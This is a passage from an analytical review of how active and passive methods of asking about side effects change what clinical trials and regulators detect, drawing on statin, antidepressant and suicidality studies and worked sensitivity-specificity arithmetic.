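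### Muscle pain in the large statin trials

The Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration, which pools individual patients' records from large statin trials, has measured the drug's share of muscle symptoms in a much broader population. *Effect of statin therapy on muscle symptoms* (Reith, Baigent and colleagues, 2022) analysed 19 blinded trials with 123,940 participants. Over a median of 4.3 years, 27.1 percent of participants on a statin and 26.6 percent on placebo reported muscle pain or weakness.

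Nearly all the excess arose in the first year, when the rate was 7% higher on statins. About 100 of every 107 reports on a statin would have occurred anyway, so the drug caused about one in 15, or 11 extra cases per 1,000 people in that year.

The share of patients who reported muscle symptoms in the first year ranged from 1.0 percent in one trial to 60.5 percent in another, which Reith and colleagues attribute to how actively trial staff asked about them. The ratio of the statin rate to the placebo rate did not clearly change with the overall reporting rate. If that ratio is constant, active questioning picks up drug effects and background aches in the same proportion as passive recording does, and about one in 15 of the extra reports is caused by the drug. The researchers found the lack of a clear trend puzzling, because they expected more irrelevant complaints in the trials with high reporting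 rates, which would push the ratio towards 1. They concede that the analysis may have lacked the statistical power to detect such a trend.

A constant ratio would also mean that the figure of 11 per 1,000 depends on how participants were asked about side effects. At that ratio, the statin would cause fewer than one case per 1,000 people in the trial with the lowest reporting rate and about 40 per 1,000 in the trial with the highest.

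The share caused by the drug varies greatly between side effects. The table shows the same calculation for several results, including the pooled SSRI trials on orgasm. Myopathy is muscle disease, which is rare but much more serious than ordinary aches.

| Event | Drug | Rate on drug divided by rate on placebo | Share of cases on the drug that it caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| New trouble with orgasm | SSRIs | 3.3 | 70% |
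| Myopathy, first year | Statins | 3.0 | 67% |
| Abnormal liver enzymes | Statins | 1.4 | 29% |
| Muscle pain or weakness, first year | Statins | 1.07 | 7% |

The share of extra reports caused by the drug varies between checklists, and between items on the same checklist. It depends on how common the problem is without the drug and how strongly the drug causes it. Muscle pain is common in people in their sixties, so when a checklist asks statin users of that age about it, most of the aches they report will have nothing to do with the statin. But when people who had no trouble with orgasm before starting an SSRI report such trouble on a checklist, the drug will usually be the cause.

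### Did the statin trials ask enough?

The liver figure comes from the collaboration's later analysis, *Assessment of adverse effects attributed to statin therapy in product labels* (Reith, Blackwell and colleagues, 2026). The researchers searched the same 19 trials for 66 side effects listed in statins' product information, leaving out muscle problems and diabetes. Only four were significantly more common on statins. Two were abnormal liver tests, and the others were oedema, which is swelling from fluid, and changes in the urine. Higher doses produced more abnormal liver tests but no clear increase in the other two, so the researchers doubt that statins cause those. They found no significant excess of memory loss, depression, disturbed sleep or sexual dysfunction, and want regulators to revise the labels.

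One objection is that trials can't detect side effects that participants aren't asked about, and the paper's description of the trials gives this some support. One trial collected mainly serious adverse events, and three others collected only serious events and a selection of the rest. These four trials had 46,829 participants, 38 percent of the total. The other 15 collected all adverse events, but investigators can record every event participants report without asking about specific ones.

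Reith and colleagues reply that trials don't need to collect events in the same way, because the analysis compares each statin group only with the placebo group in its own trial. This is a good answer to the charge of bias if staff miss events equally often in both groups, but it doesn't help with events that hardly anyone recorded. The researchers calculate that they had a good chance of detecting a 9 percent increase in a problem that affects 1 percent of placebo patients a year. If staff recorded only one case in ten, the apparent rate would be 0.1 percent, and the increase would have to be much larger to be detected.

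They also argue that the trials did detect muscle symptoms and diabetes, so they would probably have detected other real effects. But diabetes and abnormal liver enzymes show up in blood tests, and many of the trials required staff to monitor the liver. Detecting harms that staff tested for is weak evidence that the trials would have detected harms that patients had to mention.

The strength of the objection depends on the symptom. It is fairly weak for muscle pain, since trials in which more than half of the patients reported pain did not give a clearly different ratio. However, STOMP, a smaller trial designed specifically to study statins and muscle, supports the critics. It found muscle pain in 9.4 percent of people after six months on a high dose of atorvastatin and in 4.6 percent on placebo, according to *Statin intolerance and statin-associated muscular pain*. That is a ratio of 2,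 compared with 1.11 for high-intensity treatment in the first year of the pooled trials. The pooled figure deserves more weight because it is based on far more people.

Two of the large trials assessed memory in more detail and also found no harm. The doubt is greatest for sexual dysfunction, because so few antidepressant patients reported it without being asked. The analysis makes a large effect of statins on sexual function unlikely, but a trial that asked every participant about it would be more convincing.

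### Are the extra reports trivial?

The severity of a symptom does not show whether the drug caused it. In the statin trials, the muscle symptoms that the drug caused were no more severe on average than the others. But if checklists added only trivial complaints, it would matter less whether the drug had caused them.

In ten of the studies in Allen and colleagues' review, researchers asked the same patients both kinds of question and compared the nature of the answers. In six of them, the open question tended to bring out the more severe or bothersome events. In Reilly and colleagues' (1992) study, cardiology patients had mentioned only 6 percent of their checklist symptoms when asked the open question. Yet only 18 percent of the symptoms that bothered them a lot or extremely first came to light through the checklist. People seem to mention what troubles them most when asked an open question.

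Rabkin and colleagues were among the six, and they found that events from the general inquiry were more distressing on average and interfered more with daily life. But the checklist found 61 percent of the severe or very severe events, because it found many more events altogether. Suppose a general inquiry brings out ten events, four of them severe, and a checklist brings out 50 more, six of them severe. The general inquiry has the higher proportion of severe events (40 percent against 12), but a trial that relied on it alone would miss six of the ten severe events.

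Each method found about half of the events that led Rabkin's clinicians to change a patient's treatment. Those from the general inquiry led to bigger changes, such as stopping the drug, and all of these were in patients on a real drug. The volunteered events may therefore have included more of the serious drug reactions, although clinicians may also take a complaint more seriously when the patient raises it.

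The severity of the events found also varies with the kind of checklist. In Greenhill's study of children on psychiatric medication, 54 percent of the events from the general questions were moderate or severe, compared with 75 percent from the questions about known drug effects and 37 percent from the long review of body systems. Even so, that review found six of the 17 severe events.

Sheftell and colleagues (2004) questioned 415 people with migraine and found no overall difference in severity between events reported on a checklist and those reported in answer to an open question. But 31 people (7.5 percent) rated an event as severe on the checklist after leaving it out of their answer to the open question.

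Checklists can also miss side effects that matter a great deal to patients. In Monteiro's trial of clomipramine, 36 percent of the patients who described drug-induced sexual problems in an interview had not reported them on an earlier checklist. The problems worried these patients, and some were secretly cutting their dose to avoid them. Nobody on placebo reported such problems, so the drug almost certainly caused the extra ones found by interview.

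## Does more thorough questioning make it easier to tell drug from placebo?

More thorough questioning makes it easier to tell drug from placebo if it finds many more real cases without adding too many false ones. A checklist finds more events in both groups, and the extra reports help only if they increase the difference between the groups more than they increase the noise. Simple arithmetic shows when that happens, but the trials that have compared methods are too few, and mostly too small, to show how often it happens in practice.

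### From the true rate to the observed rate

Suppose that a share p of the patients in a group really have a symptom. A method with sensitivity Se correctly records Se × p of the group as affected. The remaining 1 − p do not have the symptom, but the method wrongly records it in a share 1 − Sp of them, where Sp is its specificity. Adding the two gives the rate that the trial reports:

observed rate = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

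Call the true rate p₁ on the drug and p₀ on placebo. Subtracting one observed rate from the other leaves Se × (p₁ − p₀) from the real cases, minus (1 − Sp) × (p₁ − p₀) because the drug group has fewer unaffected people who could be wrongly recorded. So:

observed risk difference = (Se + Sp − 1) × (p₁ − p₀)

Missed cases and false reports therefore both shrink the difference, which can hide a side effect. A perfect method multiplies the difference by 1, and tossing a coin for each patient (Se and Sp both 0.5) multiplies it by 0. If the drug has no effect, p₁ − p₀ is 0, and even a bad checklist will produce no difference on average, as long as it makes the same errors in both groups.

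If there are no false reports and a method detects the same share of true cases (Se) in both groups, the observed rates are Se × p₁ on the drug and Se × p₀ on placebo, where p₁ and p₀ are the true rates. Se cancels when one is divided by the other, so even a method that misses nine cases in ten gives the right risk ratio on average. False reports add a similar amount to both rates, which pulls the ratio toward 1. For example, if 30 percent of patients on the drug and 10 percent on placebo have a symptom, the true ratio is 3. If false reports add 20 percentage points to each rate, the ratio falls to 1.7.

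### An invented drug, asked about in five ways

The table applies these formulas to a drug that raises the true rate of a symptom from 10 to 30 percent. The last column gives the approximate number of patients each group needs for the trial to have an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5 percent level (80 percent power).

| Method | Se | Sp | Rate on drug | Rate on placebo | Difference (points) | Ratio | Patients per group |
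|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 1.00 | 30% | 10% | 20 | 3.0 | 60 |
| Passive, misses most cases | 0.15 | 0.99 | 5.2% | 2.4% | 2.8 | 2.2 | 730 |
| Good checklist | 0.90 | 0.85 | 37.5% | 22.5% | 15 | 1.7 | 140 |
| Good open question | 0.50 | 0.99 | 15.7% | 5.9% | 9.8 | 2.7 | 150 |
| Loose checklist | 0.90 | 0.60 | 55% | 45% | 10 | 1.2 | 390 |

A standard approximation for the number of patients needed in each group is 7.85 × [q₁(1 − q₁) + q₀(1 − q₀)] ÷ (q₁ − q₀)², where q₁ and q₀ are the observed rates. The part in square brackets measures the noise and is largest when about half of the patients report the symptom.

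Replacing the passive method with the good checklist cuts the number of patients needed per group from 730 to 140, even though the checklist wrongly records the symptom in 15 percent of unaffected patients and gives a ratio further from the true value of 3. The passive method recorded so few cases that a gap of 2.8 points between the groups could easily be due to chance.

Now suppose that the open question is better and the checklist worse. The open question detects half of the real cases, and a trial using it needs 150 patients per group. A trial using the checklist needs 390, although the checklist detects nearly all the cases and shows a slightly larger difference between drug and placebo. Two fifths of the unaffected patients answer yes on the checklist, so the observed rates in both groups are close to 50 percent, where chance variation is greatest.

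How much a checklist helps therefore depends largely on how many cases an open question misses. In the antidepressant studies, between 14 and 51 percent of the patients who confirmed a sexual problem when asked directly had already mentioned it. If all the confirmed problems were real, volunteered reporting was about as sensitive as the table's passive method at the low end of that range and about as sensitive as its good open question at the high end. A checklist would have helped a lot at the low end and might have made little difference at the high end.

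Specificity matters more when the symptom is rare. If the true rates are 3 percent and 1 percent instead of 30 and 10, the good open question needs about 3,200 patients per group and the good checklist about 9,600, because nearly everyone is unaffected and false reports outnumber real cases. The checklist's advantage over the very insensitive passive method also shrinks, though that method would still need about 25,000.

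Researchers can make a checklist stricter after patients have filled it in, for instance by counting only problems that patients rate as moderate or severe. Suppose this lowers the good checklist's sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.70 but raises its specificity from 0.85 to 0.95. The trial would then need about 130 patients per group, slightly fewer than before, and the ratio would rise to 2.1. Counting only symptoms that were absent before treatment can have a similar effect.

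That is because the false reports in these formulas can include truthful answers. A patient who has had headaches for years may truthfully tick "headache". But if the trial is meant to count only new headaches, her answer adds to her group's count just as a wrong answer would.

### Three Eli Lilly trials

The best real test of these ideas comes from the drug company Eli Lilly. In *Detecting treatment emergent adverse events in clinical trials*, Wernicke, Faries and colleagues (2005) used three blinded, placebo-controlled trials in which the same patients answered both an open question and a questionnaire. According to Allen and colleagues, the trials had 653 patients. The questionnaire had 30 items in the trial of children, 24 in the trial of children and adolescents, and 47 in the trial of adults.

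The researchers chose 29 symptoms that both methods had recorded. For each one, they divided the rate on the drug by the rate on placebo, once using answers to the open question and once using the questionnaire. They then divided the open-question ratio by the questionnaire ratio. A result above 1 meant that the open question showed a larger relative difference between drug and placebo.

The result was above 1 for 22 of the 29 symptoms, though most of the individual results were not statistically significant. If each result were equally likely to be above or below 1, 22 or more would be above 1 only about once in 250 times. This chance would be correct only if the symptoms were independent, but they came from the same patients and some probably tend to occur together, so the evidence is weaker.

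Yet drug and placebo differed significantly on nine symptoms with the questionnaires and on only five with the open question. Wernicke and colleagues say this is partly because the difference in percentages between drug and placebo was more often larger with the questionnaires. Similarly, for the invented drug, the passive method has a higher ratio than the good checklist (2.2 against 1.7) but a much smaller difference (2.8 points against 15), and it needs five times as many patients to tell drug from placebo.

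The ratio of drug to placebo reports can be high even when few patients report a symptom. If four of 100 patients on a drug volunteer the symptom and one of 100 on placebo does, the ratio is 4, but chance could easily produce that difference. If 40 on the drug and 20 on placebo tick it on a checklist, the ratio is 2, but chance would rarely produce a difference that large.

Wernicke and colleagues concluded that it was not clear whether questionnaires are better at detecting drug effects. Which measure matters depends on what someone wants to know. A doctor trying to tell whether the drug caused a patient's symptom needs the ratio. With the invented drug, about 54 percent of the passive reports from patients taking it are due to the drug, compared with 40 percent of the reports on the good checklist. For a trial team trying to find out whether the drug causes the symptom at all, nine significant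 differences are better than five.

The nine-to-five result is not decisive either, because a margin of four symptoms could be luck. Testing 29 symptoms at the 5 percent level would also produce one or two significant differences on average, even if the drugs had no effect on any of them. A longer list produces more of these false alarms unless researchers set a stricter standard for each symptom. Testing the 53 symptoms on the saw palmetto checklist at the same level would produce two or three on average.

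### Trials that point in different directions

Other trials have used both methods to compare two drugs, or a drug with placebo, but most were not designed to test which method separates the groups better.

Downing and colleagues (1970) studied 123 American patients with anxiety or depression taking either a placebo or one of several antidepressants or tranquillisers. Doctors first asked "How are you feeling?" and, if that brought up nothing about the drug, "How does the drug make you feel?" They then went through a list of 28 symptoms, five of which the drugs were very unlikely to cause. The open questions identified 45 patients with a side effect and the list identified 65. Only the list showed a significant difference between drug and placebo.

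Downing's team counted a symptom only if the patient blamed it on the medicine. This rule may have kept many everyday aches out of the count, even though patients are unreliable judges of cause. If so, the list gained sensitivity and lost less specificity than it would have by counting every symptom.

Nicholls and colleagues (1980) gave 24 people with high blood pressure labetalol and propranolol in turn. Patients volunteered an average of 1.6 symptoms on labetalol and 1.5 on propranolol. They reported 5.4 and 3.6 on a questionnaire, a significant difference. The questionnaire increased the ratio between the drugs as well as the difference, unlike in most of the Lilly comparisons, but the trial was very small.

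The Belgian trial of isradipine and amlodipine had the opposite result. The two groups differed significantly on the open question, both in adverse events overall and in swollen ankles, but not on the six-item questionnaire. Hermans and colleagues had found more complaints with the questionnaire even before treatment, so it may have picked up more complaints unrelated to either drug.

The largest trial is harder to place. Rosenthal, Bahrmann and colleagues (1996), in *Analysis of adverse effects among patients with essential hypertension*, compared 5,053 patients on quinapril with 506 on metoprolol. Allen and colleagues write that only the questionnaire found a significant difference between the drugs. But their own table has it the other way round, with a P value of 0.027 for the doctor's interview and 0.078 for the questionnaire. (A P value is the probability of a difference at least this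 large if the drugs were really the same, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05.)

The table is probably right, because its P values roughly fit the sizes of the groups and the shares of patients who reported something. The drugs differed by about 3 percentage points in the interview and about 4 on the questionnaire. The questionnaire's larger difference was less statistically significant because half of all patients reported something on it, compared with 13 percent in the interview, which made random variation greater. The loose checklist in the invented example has the same problem.

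Rosenthal and colleagues emphasise a different result. Quinapril is an ACE inhibitor, a class of drugs that can cause coughing and disturb the sense of taste. Neither method showed a difference between quinapril and metoprolol in these typical reactions. So the trial gives at most weak support for the open question and none for the questionnaire.

The table lists these trials and two more. O'Connell and colleagues (2007) compared a contraceptive pill with placebo in 76 adolescent girls, and Borghi's trial tested a beta-blocker and a diuretic.

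| Comparison | Patients | Open question or volunteered reports | Checklist or questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric drugs and placebo | 123 | No significant difference | Significant difference |
| Labetalol and propranolol | 24 | 1.6 and 1.5 symptoms each, not significant | 5.4 and 3.6 symptoms each, significant |
| Isradipine and amlodipine | 205 | Significant difference | No significant difference |
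| Quinapril and metoprolol | 5,559 | About 3 points apart, significant | About 4 points apart, not significant |
| Contraceptive pill and placebo | 76 | Median of one event in both groups | Median of two events in both groups |
| Beta-blocker and diuretic | 223 | 45% and 57% of patients affected | 65% and 69% of patients affected |

Borghi's trial comes close to the ideal design, because different patients received the blank card and the checklist. The gap between the drugs was about 11 points on the blank card and 4 on the checklist. Just over 100 patients used each form, so the difference between those gaps could be due to chance, and Allen and colleagues saw no real difference between the methods.

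Passive reporting can be enough when the side effect is distinctive and the trial is large. In the Norwegian trial of 828 patients, 8.5 percent of those on lisinopril, another ACE inhibitor, volunteered a cough, compared with 3.1 percent on nifedipine, a highly significant difference. Direct questioning also showed that non-smokers coughed more often than smokers (16 percent against 7), which the volunteered reports had not shown.

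Two detailed methods can also give different results. Lundberg (1980) gave 12 healthy men two antihistamines and asked them to complete an inventory of 54 bodily feelings and a 24-item rating scale. The inventory showed drug effects on six symptoms, while the rating scale showed none.

Allen and colleagues could not conclude whether the method affects a trial's ability to detect a difference between groups. They suggest three possible reasons for the mixed results: the trials may have been too small, neither method may be better, or the treatments may have been equally safe. Their verdict is fair. It would be a mistake to instead count how often each method gave a significant result, because the two methods can agree closely even when only one result is significant, as in the quinapril trial, where the differences were 3 and 4 points.

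A better test would compare the size of the drug effect found by each method, as Wernicke and colleagues did, but in far more patients. Ideally, researchers would randomise patients both to drug or placebo and to a method of questioning. The arithmetic also suggests that the answer may vary by symptom. When Monteiro and colleagues tested clomipramine, no placebo patient reported a sexual problem by any method, so better questions could only widen the gap between drug and placebo. Extra reports of headache, however, would mostly be unrelated to the drug.

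### When patients guess what they are taking

All this arithmetic assumes that a method makes the same errors in both groups. Blinding is supposed to ensure that, but a woman with a dry mouth may guess she is on the real drug and then answer yes to other items on the list she would otherwise have dismissed.

Suppose that a drug has no effect on headaches, which 10 percent of patients in both groups have. The good checklist records headaches in 22.5 percent of the placebo group. In the drug group, many patients have correctly guessed that they are taking the drug and are more inclined to say yes, so specificity falls from 0.85 to 0.75. The checklist therefore records headaches in 0.90 × 10 percent plus 0.25 × 90 percent, or 31.5 percent, of that group. The trial shows a difference of 9 points when the true difference is zero. With about 380 patients per group, it would have an 80 percent chance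 of finding this false difference statistically significant, and a larger trial would have a higher chance.

Open questions have the same weakness. Suppose that patients who think they are on the drug are twice as likely to volunteer a headache, so that sensitivity rises from 0.15 to 0.30 in the drug group. The observed rates are then 3.9 percent and 2.4 percent. The false difference is 1.5 percentage points, but the false ratio is 1.6, compared with 1.4 for the checklist. Open questions also leave more to the judgement of patients and staff than a written checklist, where everyone gets the same questions. Staff may follow up a vague answer more eagerly if they suspect that the patient is on the drug.

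If patients get headaches because they guess they are on the drug, the extra cases are real, and the formulas include them in the true rate on the drug, even though the drug's chemistry did not cause them. Outside blinded trials, patients know what they are taking, and *Atorvastatin Safety Reappraised* lists expectation as one possible reason why surveys of people on statins find more symptoms than blinded trials do.

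Doctors can also make unequal errors, as in the lung cancer trial, where they missed more of the side effects they did not expect. If two drugs each cause nausea in 30 percent of patients, and doctors notice 60 percent of the cases on one drug and 40 percent on the other, the recorded rates will be 18 and 12 percent.

In the arthritis trial by Huskisson and Wojtulewski, the method of detecting side effects may have affected the results for two drugs unequally. When staff added a checklist, fenoprofen's scores for hearing problems, stomach and bowel complaints, and all other side effects each rose two- to threefold. Aspirin's score for hearing problems did not change. The trial had only 60 patients, and the researchers did not assign the methods at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

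### Comparing and combining trials that asked differently

Most people who use side-effect data want to compare drugs or calculate an average across several trials. When those trials used different methods to collect side effects, the method can affect the results more than the drugs do.

Suppose one company tests the invented drug with the passive method and another tests an identical drug with the good checklist. The raw rates of 5.2 and 37.5 percent are not comparable. Subtracting the placebo rates leaves differences of 2.8 and 15 points, so the second drug still seems about five times as bad. Dividing by the placebo rates instead gives ratios of 2.2 and 1.7, which may lead a reader to conclude that the first drug is riskier.

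A safer drug can also look worse than a more harmful one if its trial uses a checklist and the other trial is passive. If the second drug really caused the symptom in only 20 percent of patients, half as many extra cases as the first, the checklist would still show a difference of 7.5 points, nearly three times the 2.8 points that the passive trial found for the more harmful drug.

Averaging the trials does not solve the problem. Suppose an analyst combines two trials of the invented drug, each with 200 patients per group, one using the passive method and the other the good checklist. A standard fixed-effect analysis gives more weight to trials with less chance variation. Low rates vary less in absolute terms, so the passive trial gets about 85 percent of the weight, and the average difference is 4.6 points, although the true difference is 20. A random-effects analysis, which allows for real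 differences between trials and weights them more evenly, would give about 8 points.

If the analyst combines ratios instead, the weights reverse. A ratio based on a few cases is very uncertain, so the checklist trial gets about 92 percent of the weight, and the combined ratio is 1.7 instead of the true 3. The choice between differences and ratios would therefore largely determine which method of questioning patients has more influence on the combined result.

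The analyst would probably notice that the two trials disagree, but might attribute the disagreement to the dose or the kind of patient. Analysing trials separately by method would help prevent this mistake, but poor descriptions of the methods can make this impossible, as they did for one of the reviews that Howick and colleagues covered.

In principle, an analyst who knew a method's sensitivity and specificity could recover the true difference by dividing the observed difference by (Se + Sp − 1). For the passive trial, that is 2.8 ÷ 0.14, or 20 points. But when the method is weak, a small error in either value changes the estimate a lot. If the analyst thought the sensitivity was 0.25 instead of 0.15, the estimate would be 2.8 ÷ 0.24, or about 12 points. An error of the same size matters less in the checklist trial, where overestimating the specificity at 0.95 instead of 0.85 would give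 15 ÷ 0.85, or about 18 points.

Without an independent record of what patients experienced, analysts have to guess these values. A trial that compares two drugs directly and asks everyone the same questions avoids most of this difficulty, because differences between methods can't be mistaken for differences between drugs. It still doesn't show how much harm each drug does. Dworkin and colleagues, writing about pain trials, mention combining open and targeted questions as one option. A trial that used both and reported the results separately would let later analysts compare it with older trials of either kind.

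## What do active and passive methods each miss among serious and unexpected harms?

Passive methods miss most suicidal thoughts and minor self-injuries, even in trials where staff know that patients are at risk. They seem to do better with events that put a patient in hospital, at least within trials. Active methods find more of the harms that researchers thought to look for, but their checklists don't include harms that nobody foresaw.

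### A trial that changed its method partway

TORDIA, short for Treatment of SSRI-Resistant Depression in Adolescents, enrolled 334 Americans aged 12 to 18 who were still depressed after taking an SSRI. Staff switched them to another SSRI or to venlafaxine, which also acts on noradrenaline, and gave some of them cognitive behavioural therapy. For the first 181 patients, staff relied on patients and families to report suicidal thoughts and acts. Staff questioned the other 153 weekly using a standard scale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had recommended systematic questioning, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors.

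David Brent, a psychiatrist at the University of Pittsburgh, and his colleagues published the comparison in 2009. They defined a suicidal event as new or worsening suicidal thoughts, a suicide threat or a suicide attempt. Psychiatric News reported that 8.8 percent of the first group and 20.8 percent of the second had such an event within 12 weeks. The gap was wider for self-injury without intent to die, at 2.2 percent of the first group (about four patients) and 17.6 percent of the second (about 27).

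Rates of serious events, defined as those that led to hospitalisation or were life-threatening, disabling or fatal, did not differ significantly between the two methods, probably because such events are hard to hide. If a girl is in hospital after an overdose, her parents will probably tell the trial staff, and if they don't, somebody will ask why she missed her next appointment. A small cut or a suicidal thought is easier to hide, and she can keep it to herself for weeks.

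However, the lack of a significant difference does not show that the rates were the same. In groups of this size, even a doubling from 5 to 10 percent would not have been statistically significant, so volunteered reports may have missed some serious events too.

Weekly questions also revealed suicidal events sooner, after about two weeks instead of five. For a patient in danger, finding the event three weeks earlier may matter more than whether it is eventually counted.

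The trial did not assign the two methods at random. Patients who enrolled later may have been more troubled, or more willing to talk, than those who enrolled earlier. An eightfold difference in self-injury is too large to explain that way, but the smaller gap in suicidal events could be partly due to differences between the patients. The trial also had no placebo group, and nearly 60 percent of the patients had suicidal thoughts before they started, so it cannot show how many of the extra events the drugs caused.

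### Old reports under new labels

The FDA had already encountered this problem in a much larger set of trials. In 2003 it began to worry that antidepressants might make some children suicidal, and it gathered 24 placebo-controlled trials with 4,582 young patients. Most of these trials had not asked about suicidal events systematically. Investigators described the events they heard about in their own words, and some wrote "emotional lability" for events that suggested suicidal behaviour.

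The manufacturers searched their databases for fragments of words such as "suic" and "overdos". The FDA let them discard obvious false matches, such as "gas" in "gastrointestinal". They then decided which events were suicide attempts without a common definition, and the events they counted included a girl slapping herself in the face.

The FDA asked suicide researchers at Columbia University to review the cases. Their panel read accounts of 427 events, including accidental injuries, without knowing which drug the patient had taken. They found 26 possibly suicidal events that the companies had labelled as something else, and decided that 12 supposedly suicidal events were not. In one of the 26, an 11-year-old boy had threatened to harm himself and gone into hospital, but the event was recorded only as worsening depression. The panel's review raised the total number of possibly suicidal events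 but cut the number of suicide attempts, the gravest kind, from 78 to 34.

Relabelling can't recover an event that no one recorded, and it doesn't help journal readers if a recorded event is left out of the articles. *Duty to Warn* cites a study by Hughes and colleagues that compared online registries with journal articles for 142 trials of psychiatric drugs. The articles omitted 53 percent of the suicides and 62 percent of all deaths listed in the registries. Trial staff had already detected these deaths, so the omissions occurred in reporting.

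### Two measures, two answers

The FDA's review found that young patients on antidepressants were about twice as likely as those on placebo to have a suicidal event, although none died by suicide. Psychiatric News' *FDA Officials Explain Route To Antidepressant Warnings* (2006) reports the officials' estimate that the drugs caused suicidal thoughts or behaviour in one to three of every 100 patients treated.

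Seventeen of the trials had also used a depression scale with an item about suicide, which staff completed for every patient. This measure showed no excess. The risk ratio was 0.92 for suicidal feelings getting worse and 0.93 for new ones, so the risk was, if anything, slightly lower with the drugs. The officials could not explain why the two measures disagreed.

Patients on the drugs may simply have been more likely to mention suicidal thoughts. Brent, Gibbons and colleagues (2018), in *Antidepressants in paediatric depression*, suggest that side effects could cause this, presumably because a patient who rings about nausea has an extra conversation with the staff. In TORDIA, volunteered reports found well under half of the suicidal events that weekly questions did, which left room for such a bias. If patients on a drug were twice as likely as patients on placebo to mention such thoughts,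 a harmless drug would seem to double the risk.

The scale item may equally have missed a real effect, because a single item on a depression scale is not a very good form of active ascertainment. Staff completed it at scheduled visits, so it could miss a crisis that began and ended between visits, and a patient who left the trial after a suicide attempt might never have been rated again. It also picked up ordinary ups and downs in suicidal feelings, which are common in depression and would push the ratio towards 1.

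### Asking every patient about suicide

In response, the FDA's *Suicidal Ideation and Behavior* (2012), which replaced a 2010 draft, advises companies to ask patients directly about suicidal thoughts and behaviour instead of waiting for them to report these. It concedes that the older trials identified relatively few cases, perhaps because they weren't designed to detect them. It recommends that staff ask at the start of the trial and at every visit, and sort the answers into 11 categories: five for suicidal thoughts, five for suicidal behaviour and one for self-injury without suicidal intent.

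The guidance accepts the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale for this purpose. Its screening questions take a minute or two if the patient has nothing to report, and the full interview usually takes less than ten minutes. Staff are also supposed to gather information from relatives, doctors and hospital records, as well as from the patient.

In July 2026 the FDA still listed the guidance as a draft, "not for implementation", but agency staff still work from its categories. One of them is Zimri Yaseen, a psychiatrist whose slides, *Including People with Suicidal Ideations and Behaviors in CNS Clinical Trials*, give his personal views. The slides present a colleague's analysis of antidepressant trials since 2009 that recorded suicidal thoughts in several ways. The table shows the results for two of the drugs, each with its own placebo group.

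| Source of the count | Vortioxetine | Placebo | Levomilnacipran | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton depression scale, suicide item | 10.0% | 11.7% | 16.3% | 16.6% |
| Montgomery–Åsberg depression scale, suicide item | 56.8% | 57.0% | 51.2% | 54.4% |
| Columbia scale | 15.1% | 15.7% | 26.1% | 24.2% |
| Adverse event reports | 0.3% | 0.3% | 24.1% | 22.4% |

In the vortioxetine trials, the Columbia scale recorded suicidal thoughts in about fifty times as many patients as the adverse event reports did. Patients had told staff about these thoughts when answering the scale, but staff probably didn't record the answers as adverse events, perhaps because they saw the thoughts as part of the depression. In the levomilnacipran trials the two figures nearly match, which suggests that staff there did record them as adverse events. A reader who compared only the adverse event reports would conclude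 that levomilnacipran patients had suicidal thoughts eighty times as often as vortioxetine patients.

Counts also differ by a factor of three to six among the active methods. The Montgomery–Åsberg item gives the highest count, probably because it also covers feeling tired of life. But the drug and placebo groups have similar results by every method in the table.

Suicidal behaviour is much rarer. In the adverse event reports for levomilnacipran, the rate was 0.38 percent on the drug and 0.13 percent on placebo, or about five patients and one. On the Columbia scale, the rate was 2.5 percent in both groups. The difference between five patients and one could easily be chance, but this is another case in which the passive count suggests a harm that the active count does not.

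Brent and colleagues cite a placebo-controlled trial in young people that asked systematically about suicidal events and found no difference between duloxetine, fluoxetine and placebo. (Brent receives royalties on an electronic version of the Columbia scale, so he has a financial interest in such questioning.) One such trial can't overturn the FDA's finding. By the formula in the previous section, detecting a rise from 2 to 4 percent takes about 1,100 patients per group, and the 24 trials in the FDA's review averaged about 190 patients each, across all groups. The evidence from direct questions therefore casts doubt on the doubled risk but doesn't rule it out.

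### Reports about drugs already on sale

Some harms are too rare for trials to detect reliably, however carefully staff ask about side effects. If a drug causes liver failure in one of every 10,000 users, the chance that a trial of 3,000 people will include at least one case is only 26 percent. It would take about 30,000 people to raise that chance to 95 percent. Harms this rare usually emerge after a drug goes on sale.

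National regulators therefore collect reports of suspected reactions from anyone. In the United States, patients and health professionals can report directly to the FDA through MedWatch, while manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive. Manufacturers must do so quickly if the event is serious and the drug's labelling doesn't mention it, as Merck Manuals' *FDA Adverse Events Reporting System (FAERS) Public Dashboard* explains. American doctors have no duty to report, according to the National Academies.

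In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, a database that combines its separate systems for drugs, vaccines and other products. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the requirements for submitting reports have not changed. The database should make reports easier to search, but it still depends on someone suspecting the drug and submitting a report.

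Drug reactions usually go unreported to passive systems. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study took drug reactions that researchers had found by intensive monitoring in hospitals or general practice, then calculated the share that had never reached the reporting system. The median share was 94 percent.

This figure is too uncertain to use as a multiplier. If 6 percent of reactions are reported, 60 reports would mean 1,000 reactions. But the unreported share ranged from 82 to 98 percent in the middle half of the estimates, and at those rates the same 60 reports would mean about 330 reactions or 3,000. The intensive monitoring must also have missed some reactions, which would make the true unreported share higher still. However, many unreported reactions were presumably mild and well known, and a regulator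 loses little when an upset stomach from an antibiotic goes unreported.

Serious reactions were under-reported more than TORDIA might suggest. In five general practice studies, the median under-reporting rate was 95 percent for all reactions and 80 percent for the more serious or severe ones. In five hospital studies, the median was still 95 percent for serious reactions. In nineteen studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, it was 85 percent.

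Trial staff must record a patient's hospital admission whatever its cause, and the patient's family can call them to report it. Outside a trial, people notice a serious event but may not connect it with a drug. An emergency doctor who treats a bleeding ulcer has to think of the patient's painkiller, decide that it may be to blame and find time to fill in a report form.

### Why more reports need not mean more harm

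Because so few reactions are reported, a small change in people's willingness to report can affect the number of reports much more than any change in harm. Suppose 1,000 people a year have a certain reaction to a drug and 3 percent of cases are reported, so the regulator receives 30 reports. If a television programme raises the share to 12 percent the following year, the regulator receives 120 reports, although the same number of people were harmed.

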